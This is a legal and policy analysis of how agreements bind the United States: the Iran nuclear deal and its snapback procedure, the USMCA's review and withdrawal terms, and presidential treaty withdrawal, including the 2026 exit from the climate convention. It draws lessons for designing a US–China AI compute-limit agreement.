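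Closing a market would also hurt the countries that closed it, because their businesses would lose services they used. The harm would grow if the United States raced ahead and its AI became much better than anything available to members. Each government would then be tempted to let American services back in before its neighbours did. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, outsiders had little to sell that members wanted, and less every year. Finke thinks reputation is worth more if countries with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with countries without it, though he is uncertain that they will. If those gains disappeared, a country that had raced ahead could ignore both its reputation and its lost markets.

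## Agreements made without a two-thirds Senate vote: the Iran nuclear deal and the North American trade pact

Foreign pressure would do little to keep the United States in an AI agreement, so whether it stayed would depend largely on American law and politics. A treaty needs 67 Senate votes when all 100 senators are present, and a president without those votes must use another form of agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and President Trump ended American participation in a single day. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, is a congressional-executive agreement. Trump has refused to extend it, but it remains in force.

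### Why Obama did not seek a treaty

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the EU. Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted close inspection in return for relief from nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

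At a hearing on 28 July 2015, transcribed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015), a congressman asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the deal was not a treaty. Kerry answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become physically impossible. Republicans held 54 seats, and in March 47 of them had signed an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved.

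The administration avoided even a binding executive agreement. In November 2015 the State Department told Representative Mike Pompeo that the deal was an unsigned set of political commitments, according to the legal site Lawfare. The department argued that the deal's success depended on inspections and the threat of renewed sanctions, not on its legal status. This argument was reasonable for Iranian cheating, because the United States could restore its sanctions without first proving a material breach, but the United States could also restore them if Iran complied.

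### A review law that needed only a third of one house

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, passed in May 2015, required Obama to submit the deal to Congress and barred him from waiving the sanctions Congress had imposed during a 60-day review. Congress could then approve the deal, disapprove it or do nothing. Disapproval would have removed his power to waive those sanctions, but he could veto a resolution of disapproval, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

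Under the law, Obama therefore needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto, rather than the two-thirds of the Senate required for a treaty. He did not have to use the veto, because on 10 September a motion to proceed towards disapproval fell two votes short of the 60 it needed, as Werner and Riechmann (2015) reported in *Iran nuclear deal survives after Democrats block disapproval vote*. The next day the House of Representatives rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 votes to 162, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* (2015). The review period expired on 17 September, and the deal went ahead although a majority of both houses opposed it.

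*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that bypassing Congress and choosing an unsigned political commitment contributed to the later American exit. This is politically plausible, because no Republican in either house had voted for the deal, so Trump's party had no past votes for it to defend. It is weaker as a legal explanation, since President Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved, without asking Congress. The alternative to an unsigned commitment in 2015 was also probably no deal at all.

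### Leaving without notice

The Iran nuclear deal had no exit clause. Congress's sanctions remained law, and the president suspended them by signing waivers that mostly lasted 120 or 180 days. Staying in the deal required the president to keep renewing the waivers, so a president could leave by letting them lapse. Like New START's expiry date, this favoured a president who disliked the agreement.

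The review law also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief served American interests. Trump declined to certify in October 2017, which gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions through a fast-track procedure. Congress did not restore them, which left the decision to Trump.

On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Iran nuclear deal. He did not have to cite extraordinary events or show that Iran had broken the deal, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Sanctions returned after 90 days for some industries and 180 for others, which gave companies time to wind down their business with Iran. Two months earlier Brian Hook, who was negotiating with European governments about the deal, had called it "a political commitment by an administration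 that's no longer in office", according to The Algemeiner's *US Diplomat Leading Negotiations With Europe on Future of Iran Deal*.

Iran could not sue under the nuclear deal, which was only a political commitment, so it went to the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to stop obstructing trade in food, medicine and aircraft safety parts. The same day, the United States announced that it would end the friendship treaty, which required a year's notice, whereas it had left the nuclear deal without a notice period.

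Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, and American negotiators said they could not give one. The talks failed for other reasons too. China would have good reason to ask for the same guarantee in any AI negotiation, especially since Trump has also withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement twice without asking Congress.

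### How snapback worked

The negotiators prepared for Iranian cheating. New UN sanctions need nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal and ended the earlier UN sanctions, got around this by changing what the Council would vote on. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) describes the procedure.

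1. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council that another participant was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief.
3. Like other Council resolutions, this one would fail if a permanent member vetoed it.
4. If the Council had adopted nothing when the 30 days ended, all the earlier sanctions returned automatically.

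Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions by vetoing a resolution to continue the relief, even if every other Security Council member supported it. Russia and China could not block this with their own vetoes, which could also only end the relief. The accusing state did not have to prove its case to a court or win a majority vote.

The right to restore the sanctions was temporary. According to Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council, the deal's restrictions were due to expire in stages, ending on 18 October 2025, when the Council would close the Iranian nuclear file. A permanent right would have left Iran under threat of sanctions even if it kept to the deal. Because the procedure took 30 days, a notification sent after about 18 September 2025 would have been too late.

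The United States had tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it stopped participating in the deal, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Most Council members objected, and the Council's presidents took no action. By leaving the deal, the United States had given up its best means of making Iran comply. Iran's Foreign Ministry recalled the episode in an October 2025 letter disputing the European attempt.

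### The European trigger in 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council of Iranian non-performance on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council failed to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. On 26 September it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for more time by nine votes to four, with two abstentions, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions ‘Snapback’ Deadline* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank critical of the deal. The three European governments say the sanctions returned on 28 September.

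The approaching deadline shaped this outcome. The European governments had offered to wait if Iran resumed full inspections and talks, but without a formal extension, waiting would have meant losing the right to restore UN sanctions. Security Council Report found that Western members opposed the Russian and Chinese draft because it required nothing from Iran in return for the extra time. When the right to impose a penalty has an expiry date, its holder has a reason to use it before then, even if a few more weeks of diplomacy might have worked.

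Iran, Russia and China call the snapback void, and Sedehi sets out their arguments.

- **Good faith.** Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency on 9 September, and its foreign minister said he had also reached an understanding with his French counterpart. He accused the Europeans of going ahead under American pressure.
- **Procedure.** The deal provided a sequence of 15 days in a joint commission, 15 with foreign ministers and 15 with an advisory board, followed by five days for the commission to consider the board's opinion. The Europeans began the process in 2020 but never completed it. They had earlier made the same complaint against Iran, when it reduced its own commitments without completing the steps.
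- **The Europeans' own conduct.** After the American exit, European governments did not deliver the trade and finance that the deal promised. The three governments argue that a state cannot claim rights under a bargain it does not keep. The International Court of Justice has generally treated such arguments with caution.

The procedural objection seems the strongest, because the deal is an annex to Resolution 2231 and one can read the two together. But the resolution's paragraph on snapback requires only a notification and a 30-day wait, and nobody has the authority to settle the question. Anyone drafting another snapback clause should put every condition for using it in the same paragraph.

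Sedehi also shows that Russia and China can obstruct the restored sanctions. The Council committee that would list new targets and examine violations decides by consensus, and the two governments can also stop the Council from reviving its panel of expert investigators. The UN's website lists the sanctions as back in force, and Russia has asked for that notice to be removed. The EU restored its own sanctions within a day, so Iran was affected, but the effect depended on governments that already wanted to apply sanctions.

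Snapback also worked only against Iran. It could restore the earlier UN sanctions, but there were none on the United States to restore, and the United States would have vetoed new ones. If the United States left, Iran's only remedy under the deal was to stop meeting its own commitments.

An AI agreement between the United States and China could use a more even version of this arrangement. Each government could suspend a trade measure it already uses, such as American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths, and keep the right to restore it the day the other stops complying. Neither would need a Security Council vote. The 30-day period would have to be much shorter, since a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in that time.

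### A sixteen-year term with a review in the sixth

The USMCA replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994. Congress passed the USMCA's implementing act by 385 votes to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. NAFTA had passed the Senate by 61 to 38, which is short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs.

During the USMCA negotiations, the first Trump administration proposed that the pact end after five years unless the governments renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected that companies would not invest with so little certainty. The compromise is in the official text, the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023).

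- The pact ends 16 years after it took effect, on 1 July 2036, unless all three countries agree to a further 16-year term.
- The countries hold a joint review on the sixth anniversary, when each head of government states in writing whether to extend.
- If all three agree, the term is 16 years longer and the next review follows within six years.
- If any of them declines, the countries must meet every year until the pact expires. They can still extend it at any time by an exchange of letters.
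- Separately, any country may withdraw on six months' notice without giving a reason, and the pact continues between the other two.

This design avoids the problem that ended New START, when Trump's silence in that treaty's last months was enough to end its limits. Under the trade pact, a president who declines to extend starts a ten-year countdown that a successor can stop with a letter. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and the next president will have nearly seven and a half years to agree to an extension.

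But the withdrawal clause makes the long term much less secure than it looks, because any president may decide to leave in any year. Finke's five-year AI agreement has the same weakness, since it allows withdrawal on four months' notice.

### The 2026 review

On 1 July 2026 Canada and Mexico confirmed that they wanted to extend the pact for another 16 years, but the United States declined to renew it "in its current form" (Congressional Research Service, *USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). An official told Fox Business that Trump would instead seek separate deals of up to ten years with each country (*US decides not to renew USMCA trade pact*, 2026).

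The pact therefore remains in force, with annual reviews in place of the six-year ones. In October the American government began consulting the public about the 2027 review, as Schwesig and Scharf (2026) note in *Managing Tariff Risk As USMCA Enters Annual Review*. As of early December, no extension was expected. On 4 December Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said that the bilateral tariff deal she wants would not replace the pact, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico Tariff Deal Won’t Replace Trade Pact* (2026).

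Relations with Canada are worse. Talks broke down in August, and the United States then put an extra 50 per cent duty on listed Canadian goods, including wine and cement. The Rio Times' *US-Canada Tariff Talks Face a 50% Deadline* (2026) reports that the duty applies even to goods that qualify under the pact. Trump has threatened the same rate on Canadian cars and steel from 1 January 2027. Because he is using other American trade laws, he has not needed to withdraw from the pact to take away part of what it promised.

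The pact has still protected most of the trade. In 2025 the United States collected duties on only about 13 per cent of its imports from Canada by value, probably because its broadest tariffs exempted most goods that met the pact's rules. The longer-term damage may be to investment. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) predicts that companies will hesitate to invest, and suggests that the United States could use each annual review to press for concessions.

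A member of an AI agreement could do the same by refusing every year to approve an extension until the others loosened the limits. That would be less harmful than a threat to leave within months, because the others could refuse and still have years of the agreement left. But companies would start planning for unrestricted training well before the last year, as Finke expects with any fixed end date.

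### Whether a president may leave a trade pact alone

NAFTA allowed "a Party" to withdraw on six months' notice, and the USMCA does the same, but neither text specifies who decides for the United States. Trump repeatedly threatened to leave NAFTA. In October 2018, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* that he could do so without Congress. The department kept the opinion private until December 2020.

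The opinion argues that the president may use NAFTA's exit clause as he may use any other clause. Congress approved the whole agreement, including the exit clause, and reserved no role for itself in using it. The president carries out what Congress approves and speaks for the country abroad. As an example of Congress reserving a role, the opinion cites a 1960 law that let either the president or Congress cancel certain postal privileges for Canada and Mexico.

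It then answers the objection that only Congress can repeal an Act of Congress. A congressional-executive agreement consists of two instruments, an international agreement and the statute that approves it. The president ends the international agreement by sending a notice and does not repeal the statute. In 1975 the Ford administration gave notice that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization, and in 1983 the Reagan administration did the same with UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation. The United States had joined both through Acts of Congress, and neither president sought approval to leave.

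Opponents rely on the Constitution's grant of power over foreign trade to Congress. Peck (2019), in *Withdrawing from NAFTA*, argues that a president acting alone cannot lawfully end the agreement. Others defend a "mirror principle", under which leaving needs as much legislative approval as joining did. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) reports the most damaging evidence against the Justice Department's use of history. One scholar examined how more than 80 American trade agreements ended and found fewer than five that ended without some basis in an act of Congress.

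When it considered the USMCA, the Senate Finance Committee wrote that the United States could not leave a trade agreement approved by Congress without Congress's consent. But a committee's report is not law, and Congress did not put that rule in the statute. The statute requires the president only to consult Congress before deciding about an extension, so it is fairly likely that the president can legally decline an extension without Congress's consent.

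The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president can withdraw without Congress's approval. A president who sent a withdrawal notice without that approval would have a strong practical advantage, because a notice signed by a head of state is valid under international law whatever the country's constitution requires. Canada and Mexico could then treat the United States as having withdrawn while American courts were still hearing the case. An importer facing higher tariffs could show a court a concrete loss, which members of Congress often cannot. The Justice Department's opinion left open whether Congress could forbid a withdrawal in advance.

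### What happens to the implementing statute

An implementing statute could outlast the agreement and keep the agreement's rules in force in US law. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted that withdrawal does not necessarily end the statute, because the effect depends on the statute's wording. NAFTA's statute gave Canada and Mexico tariff benefits only while the agreement was in force and the United States applied it to them, so withdrawal would have ended those benefits.

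Congress went further with the USMCA. Under section 4621 of title 19 of the U.S. Code, almost the whole implementing act ceases to have effect on the day the pact stops being in force for the United States. If a president has the power to withdraw alone, he or she can therefore end nearly all of a statute that 474 members of Congress voted for. This makes sense for trade, since a country would not want to keep its tariffs low for partners that had raised theirs.

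For an AI agreement, Congress could write the opposite rule. The act could cap training runs and keep the cap in force after a withdrawal until Congress repeals it. A president who withdrew would end the country's international obligations, but American companies would still be bound by the cap. Members who support the agreement might hesitate, because the cap would bind the United States while China pulled ahead. They could write the act so that the cap lapses if inspectors confirm that another major power has exceeded it.

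### Why one agreement has been harder to leave

| | Iran nuclear deal | USMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Political commitment | Congressional-executive agreement |
| Support in Congress | Majorities of both houses opposed | Large majorities in both houses |
| How a president leaves | Stops signing sanctions waivers | Six months' notice, perhaps with Congress's consent |
| American law if the president leaves | Suspended sanctions return | Tariff benefits end |
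| Americans who would lose | Few, mainly aircraft makers | Carmakers, farmers, retailers and many others |
| American participation | January 2016 to May 2018 | Since July 2020 |

Economic interests seem to have mattered more than legal form. In April 2017 Trump's staff drafted a notice of withdrawal from NAFTA. His agriculture secretary showed him a map of the places that would lose the most, many of which had voted for him. The president of Mexico and the prime minister of Canada telephoned to urge him to renegotiate instead, and he agreed. Companies had spent more than 20 years building supply chains that crossed the borders several times, and a six-month notice would have threatened all of them.

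The Iran deal created almost no group in the United States that stood to lose from withdrawal. American sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme still barred most trade, apart from passenger aircraft and a few goods such as carpets and pistachios. Boeing had agreed to sell Iran Air 80 aircraft, but it had delivered none when the United States left, and it did not campaign to save the deal. European companies had more to lose, but most, including the French oil company Total, gave up their Iranian projects because they valued access to the American market more.

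An older agreement between the same two countries supports this explanation. On 19 January 1981, the day before Jimmy Carter left office, the United States and Iran settled the hostage crisis by an executive agreement that Congress never approved. The agreement created a tribunal in The Hague to hear claims by Americans against Iran, and set aside Iranian money to pay the awards. Ronald Reagan, who had criticised Carter's handling of Iran, reviewed the agreement and kept it. American claimants eventually received more than $2 billion. The tribunal still exists after seven later changes of president, presumably because ending it would have hurt American companies and banks and gained the United States very little.

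Political commitments can also last. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement to restrict missile exports, dates from 1987, and the United States still takes part. Governments mostly want to refuse the sales it restricts anyway, and no president has had much to gain by leaving.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of legal form. Iran was an adversary and Canada an ally, and an agreement able to win 89 Senate votes was likely to have more supporters than one that had to avoid a vote. Legal form may partly reflect support that would have protected the agreement anyway. But the process of winning a vote can also create support. The House Democrats who negotiated changes to the USMCA's labour rules in 2019, for example, then had a reason to defend it.

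### An AI agreement in each form

An AI agreement made as a political commitment could be a joint statement in which the American and Chinese presidents promise to keep training runs below a limit and to let each other verify compliance. They could finish it within months. The American president would have to carry it out using existing powers over companies, chip exports and government contracts. A successor could abandon it on the first day in office, and China would know this when it signed. A political commitment therefore suits early steps that could be lost without serious harm, such as a channel for reporting incidents or trials of inspection methods.

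An AI agreement made as a sole executive agreement would bind the United States under international law and could include a notice period. But the president's independent powers cover matters such as diplomacy, the armed forces and the settlement of claims, so they would support limits on military AI much better than limits on private companies. President Biden had to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 when he ordered developers in October 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. If an executive agreement depended on such an order, revoking the order could leave the United States bound under international law with no domestic means of enforcing the agreement.

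An AI agreement made as a congressional-executive agreement would come with a statute that capped training, let inspectors into data centres and funded their inspections. The agreement would need a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate, because the fast-track procedure for trade agreements expired in 2021. That procedure would be a poor model anyway, because the law behind it requires that a country be able to leave on no more than six months' notice once an initial period has ended.

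The trade pact's rolling term is more useful. Suppose an AI agreement starting on 1 January 2028 had a 16-year term and a first review in 2034. A president hostile to it who served from 2029 to 2033 would not face an extension decision, and the agreement would run until 2044. Members could adjust the compute limit at the reviews, since one level could not suit 16 years of technical progress. But with the trade pact's six months' notice, the same president could withdraw the country by July 2029, so the drafters would also have to lengthen the notice period or add a lock-in.

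An AI agreement would also lack the kind of business support that the trade pact has. Carmakers invested because of the pact and would lose money if it ended. The largest AI developers would invest despite a compute limit, and they would gain if it ended. Congress could build some support by guaranteeing licensed companies access to chips and foreign markets. Developers of smaller models might also defend a limit that stopped richer rivals from outspending them. These groups would probably be weaker than the companies that wanted the limit to end.

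A president could also decline to enforce a statute that capped compute. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for most of a year while he looked for a buyer. Developers who exceeded a compute cap under such an order would still take a risk, because the law would remain in force and a later administration could prosecute them. Congress could increase that risk by setting heavy fines and a long statute of limitations.

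## Who may end a ratified treaty: United States presidents, and courts in South Africa and Britain

A United States president could probably end a Senate-approved AI treaty alone, by written notice. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. Presidents have acted alone for about a century, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether they may. In 2026 President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from a climate treaty that the Senate had approved without opposition. Courts in South Africa and Britain, by contrast, have ruled that their governments needed parliament's approval before leaving major treaties. In the Gambia and Hungary, newly elected governments cancelled a withdrawal before it took effect.

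### How presidents came to act alone

Bradley and Helfer's *Treaty Exit in the United States* describes a change in practice. Nineteenth-century presidents usually had some form of legislative approval when they left a treaty. In 1798 Congress itself declared that the country's treaties with France no longer bound it, and in 1846 it authorised President Polk to give Britain notice ending the two countries' joint occupation of Oregon.

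One of these early cases was an arms control agreement, the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817. It limited American and British warships on the Great Lakes, and either side could leave on six months' notice. In November 1864, after Confederate raiders had attacked from Canada, Lincoln's administration gave notice. Congress approved the notice afterwards, in February 1865. A month later, with the danger passing, the administration withdrew the notice, and the agreement is still in force.

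In the early twentieth century, presidents began regularly ending treaties on their own authority. In 1939, for example, Franklin Roosevelt gave Japan notice ending a commercial treaty without asking Congress. Bradley and Helfer note that most such decisions caused no controversy. The long practice is therefore weaker evidence of presidential power than it seems, since Congress has little reason to fight over a treaty that hardly anyone wants to keep.

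### Two lawsuits that settled nothing

President Carter announced in December 1978 that he would end the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan so that the United States could establish formal relations with the government in Beijing. The Senate had approved the treaty, which either party could leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and a district judge ruled that the withdrawal needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses.

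The appeals court reversed that ruling in *Goldwater v. Carter*, for three main reasons.

- The rule for making a treaty need not apply to ending one. The Senate must approve the senior officials a president appoints, for example, but the president can generally dismiss them alone.
- The president represents the country abroad, and the United States cannot make any treaty without the president's agreement. The judges knew of no case in which a treaty had stayed in force over a president's opposition.
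- The Senate had approved a treaty with an exit clause, and Carter had only used that clause.

The Supreme Court set this judgment aside in December 1979, shortly before the treaty was due to end. Four of the nine justices thought the dispute was a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. Justice Powell rejected that view but thought the case premature, because Congress as a body had taken no formal action against the withdrawal. These five formed a majority for dismissing the case without deciding who was right. The treaty then ended as Carter had planned.

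In the second lawsuit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, Representative Dennis Kucinich and other House members challenged President Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A district judge dismissed the case in December 2002, six months after the treaty had ended. The judge found that the members had no standing, because they had not suffered the personal injury required to sue, and that the issue was a political question in any case.

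Both rulings therefore left presidents free to withdraw but did not confirm that they had the power to do so. Bradley and Helfer think the Supreme Court may now be less willing to avoid such questions than it was in 1979. In 2012, for example, it rejected a political-question defence in a dispute between Congress and the president over passports for Americans born in Jerusalem. Powell's opinion suggests that a case would be stronger if Congress formally opposed a withdrawal before it took effect.

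### The argument over the president's power

Under the mainstream legal view, a US president may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the withdrawal and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an Act of Congress has limited it. This view appears in section 313 of the *Restatement (Fourth)* of American foreign relations law, a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, by the former climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith, sets out these conditions.

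Curtis Bradley, who helped to draft that part of the *Restatement*, uses historical practice to defend the view. He argues that because the constitutional text does not specify who may end a treaty, a long and open practice by one branch, accepted by the other, helps to show what the Constitution allows. Presidents have ended dozens of treaties alone since *Goldwater*, and Congress has rarely objected as an institution. Practical arguments also support the view, since the executive can act quickly, often has the best information about whether another state is complying, and can weigh a withdrawal against the rest of its foreign policy.

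Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues against a general presidential power to leave agreements on any subject. His "mirror image" rule takes a principle that some scholars apply to trade pacts and extends it to other agreements. Under this rule, a president needs the consent of either Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to leave a Senate-approved treaty, according to Nevitt and Patel (2026) in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* Koh reads *Goldwater* and *Kucinich* as refusals to decide, so he thinks they give no legal support to later withdrawals. No court has adopted his rule, though the district judge in *Goldwater* came close.

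The two sides mainly disagree about whether Congress's silence counts as acceptance. Bradley's argument depends on it doing so, but Congress may stay silent only because opponents of a withdrawal lack the votes to stop it. The president could veto a law blocking the withdrawal, and would need only 34 senators to sustain that veto, compared with the 67 needed to enter the treaty.

Koh's rule could delay the response to a breach of an arms control treaty. If inspectors discovered a rival's secret training run, a president might lose weeks waiting for Congress to vote. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting the president suspend its limits alone after a confirmed breach, while requiring a vote for any other departure. Senators could write this division of authority into their resolution of consent, since even the *Restatement* accepts limits on the president imposed there.

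Congress can also force a withdrawal. In 1986 it overrode President Reagan's veto of a sanctions law that directed him to end a tax treaty and an air services agreement with South Africa, and he ended both (Helfer 2019, *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*). Congress could try the same with an AI treaty the president supported, but overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in each house.

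### The climate convention

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved it by a voice vote with no opposition. It commits members to general goals, emissions reports and annual conferences, but sets no binding target for cutting emissions. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, so President Trump's two withdrawals from it raised little constitutional difficulty. Withdrawing from the convention does raise that difficulty, because the Senate approved joining it.

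On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 35 outside the UN system and 31 within it. For the UN bodies, the order defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding, as far as the law allowed. Biniaz and Galbraith pointed out that this definition did not make clear whether the United States would formally leave the climate convention.

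The formal notice followed on 27 February. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), which notified the other members, gives 27 February 2027 as the date the withdrawal takes effect. The convention requires one year's notice and bars members from withdrawing in their first three years, a period that ended for the United States in the 1990s. The UN Secretary-General accepted the notice without examining who in Washington had approved it. No other country has left the convention.

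By early December 2026, apparently nobody had sued to stop the withdrawal. In January a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, called it illegal and said the group was looking at its legal options (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations*). Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, explains why a case would be hard to bring. Climate change harms everybody, so a person or state can't easily show a distinctive injury. The convention also requires no particular cut in emissions, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove that American membership would have prevented any given flood. Bradley expects even a plaintiff with standing to lose, because a court would either call the matter a political question or agree with Trump.

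Nevitt and Patel apply Justice Jackson's test from the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Under this test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act, least when Congress has opposed it, and in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has done neither. Opponents of the withdrawal can point to the Senate's vote in 1992 and Congress's later funding of the convention's work. The administration can answer that neither amounts to a current objection. Nevitt and Patel think the withdrawal falls in the middle zone, where Congress's inaction helps the president.

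The withdrawal has come up in court only indirectly. In 2025 the Justice Department sued Vermont and New York over state laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage, arguing that the laws interfered with a foreign policy based partly on American membership of the convention. Westrate, in *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations*, argues that leaving undermines this claim. In an April 2026 brief, the department argued that the planned withdrawal instead strengthened its case against New York, according to E&E News' *DOJ*. A ruling in these cases could discuss the withdrawal without deciding whether Trump had the power to withdraw.

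An AI treaty might produce plaintiffs with a stronger claim to standing. If its implementing law guaranteed licensed companies access to foreign chips or markets, a company that lost a contract because the United States withdrew could show a financial loss, much as an importer facing higher tariffs could after an exit from a trade pact. Judges would then have less reason to dismiss the case, though they might still decline to decide the constitutional question.

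### Returning on the old consent

A president who can withdraw from a treaty alone may also be able to rejoin it alone. Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent survives the withdrawal. The Senate's resolution authorised the president to ratify the convention without setting a time limit or requiring unbroken membership. A notice of withdrawal ends the country's membership but does not repeal the resolution, so a later president may use it again. The Justice Department reasoned similarly about the North American Free Trade Agreement when it concluded that a notice could end the agreement without repealing the statute that approved it.

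Biniaz and Galbraith write that a president who wants to rejoin a treaty could also ask the Senate for a second vote, ask both houses for ordinary legislation, or try to rejoin on independent constitutional authority.

International law allows a quick return. A state becomes a member of the convention 90 days after it deposits its instrument, and of the Paris Agreement 30 days after it deposits another. A president who took office on 20 January 2029 and acted that day could have the country back in both by about 20 May.

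Other lawyers doubt that it would be so simple. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University considers it unsettled whether a president may withdraw alone and whether the next one may rejoin without a new vote, according to Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*. Some opponents of the withdrawal fear that rejoining would require a two-thirds vote that no president could win. Congress could remove the doubt by cancelling the old consent, because in American law a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty or resolution. In January Senator John Barrasso and other Republicans introduced a bill that would require a two-thirds vote to join or rejoin any climate agreement, according to K2 Radio's *Barrasso Introduces the No Climate Treaties Act*.

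If Galbraith is right, Senate approval may not stop a hostile president from leaving an agreement, but it lets a later president rejoin without having to find 67 votes again. The climate treaties also show the drawback of easy exit and re-entry, since the United States has entered and left the Paris Agreement twice. Nevitt and Patel warn that neither allies nor adversaries can rely on American commitments that may end with each administration.

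Keeping the Senate's original consent in force after a withdrawal would help an AI treaty with many members more than one between the United States and China, which would end when either country left. To restore that treaty after leaving, the United States would need China's agreement, and China could ask for better terms because of the earlier withdrawal.

Time outside the treaty also matters more for AI than for climate. After three years away, a country may rejoin a climate treaty with higher emissions than if it had stayed, but it could rejoin a compute limit with models that the other members had promised not to build. Drafters could require a returning country to declare those models and place them under joint control, though this would discourage a later government from rejoining.

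Senators who support an AI treaty would do better to state expressly that their consent covers a return after withdrawal than to provide that it lapses if a president withdraws. A lapse would make withdrawal harder to undo, which could restrain a president who wanted only to bargain. But it would help a president who wanted to leave for good, because the next president could not rejoin on the original consent.

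### South Africa and Britain

The South African case arose from a visit by Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2015. The International Criminal Court had charged him, and South Africa, as a member, had a duty to arrest him, but the government let him leave. On 19 October 2016 it gave notice of withdrawal from the Court, arguing that the duty conflicted with the immunity that international law gives heads of state.

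South Africa's constitution, like the American one, has no provision on leaving treaties. The executive negotiates and signs them, but most bind the country only after parliament approves them. When the government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, the High Court therefore had to decide whether the notice was more like a signature or a ratification. On 22 February 2017 it chose ratification, because a signature alone changes little while a notice of withdrawal ends the country's obligations. It added that the executive cannot reverse parliament's decision to be bound by a treaty on its own. The court found the notice invalid and ordered the government to revoke it. The government did so in March and never obtained parliament's approval for a new one, and South Africa is still a member.

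In Britain the government may make and leave treaties without parliament, but it may not change statutes. After the 2016 referendum on the European Union, Theresa May's government planned to give notice of withdrawal on its own authority. In January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Miller* case that the government needed an Act of Parliament. The European Communities Act of 1972 had made EU law a source of British law that prevailed over other statutes, and leaving would remove rights that people held under it. The judges accepted that parliament could have made those rights last only as long as the government chose to stay in the EU, but found no sign that parliament had intended this. Parliament passed a short Act, and May gave notice on 29 March.

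The two rulings had very different effects, and they show that requiring a legislative vote protects a treaty only if the legislature wants to keep it. In South Africa, the need for approval ended the withdrawal. In Britain, parliament gave its approval in about two months because most members were unwilling to defy the referendum.

Bradley and Helfer doubt that American courts would follow the South African or British courts. The United States has joined no treaty that changes its legal system the way the EU treaties changed Britain's. The South African judges did not address the argument that a legislature which approves an exit clause has accepted that the executive may use it. History also carries more weight in interpreting an old, brief constitution like the American one than a recent, detailed one. But they think the case for a legislative vote is stronger when a treaty has effects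 in domestic law, because leaving may upset rights that people rely on. An AI treaty would have such effects if its implementing statute licensed companies and admitted inspectors to data centres.

American law on ending treaties is typical, though it receives unusual attention. Helfer reports that 43 of 190 written constitutions deal with leaving treaties, and 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits. In most other countries the rules are unclear, and the executive normally decides. China's constitution gives the power to end important treaties to a standing committee of the legislature, but in practice that committee follows the Communist Party's leaders.

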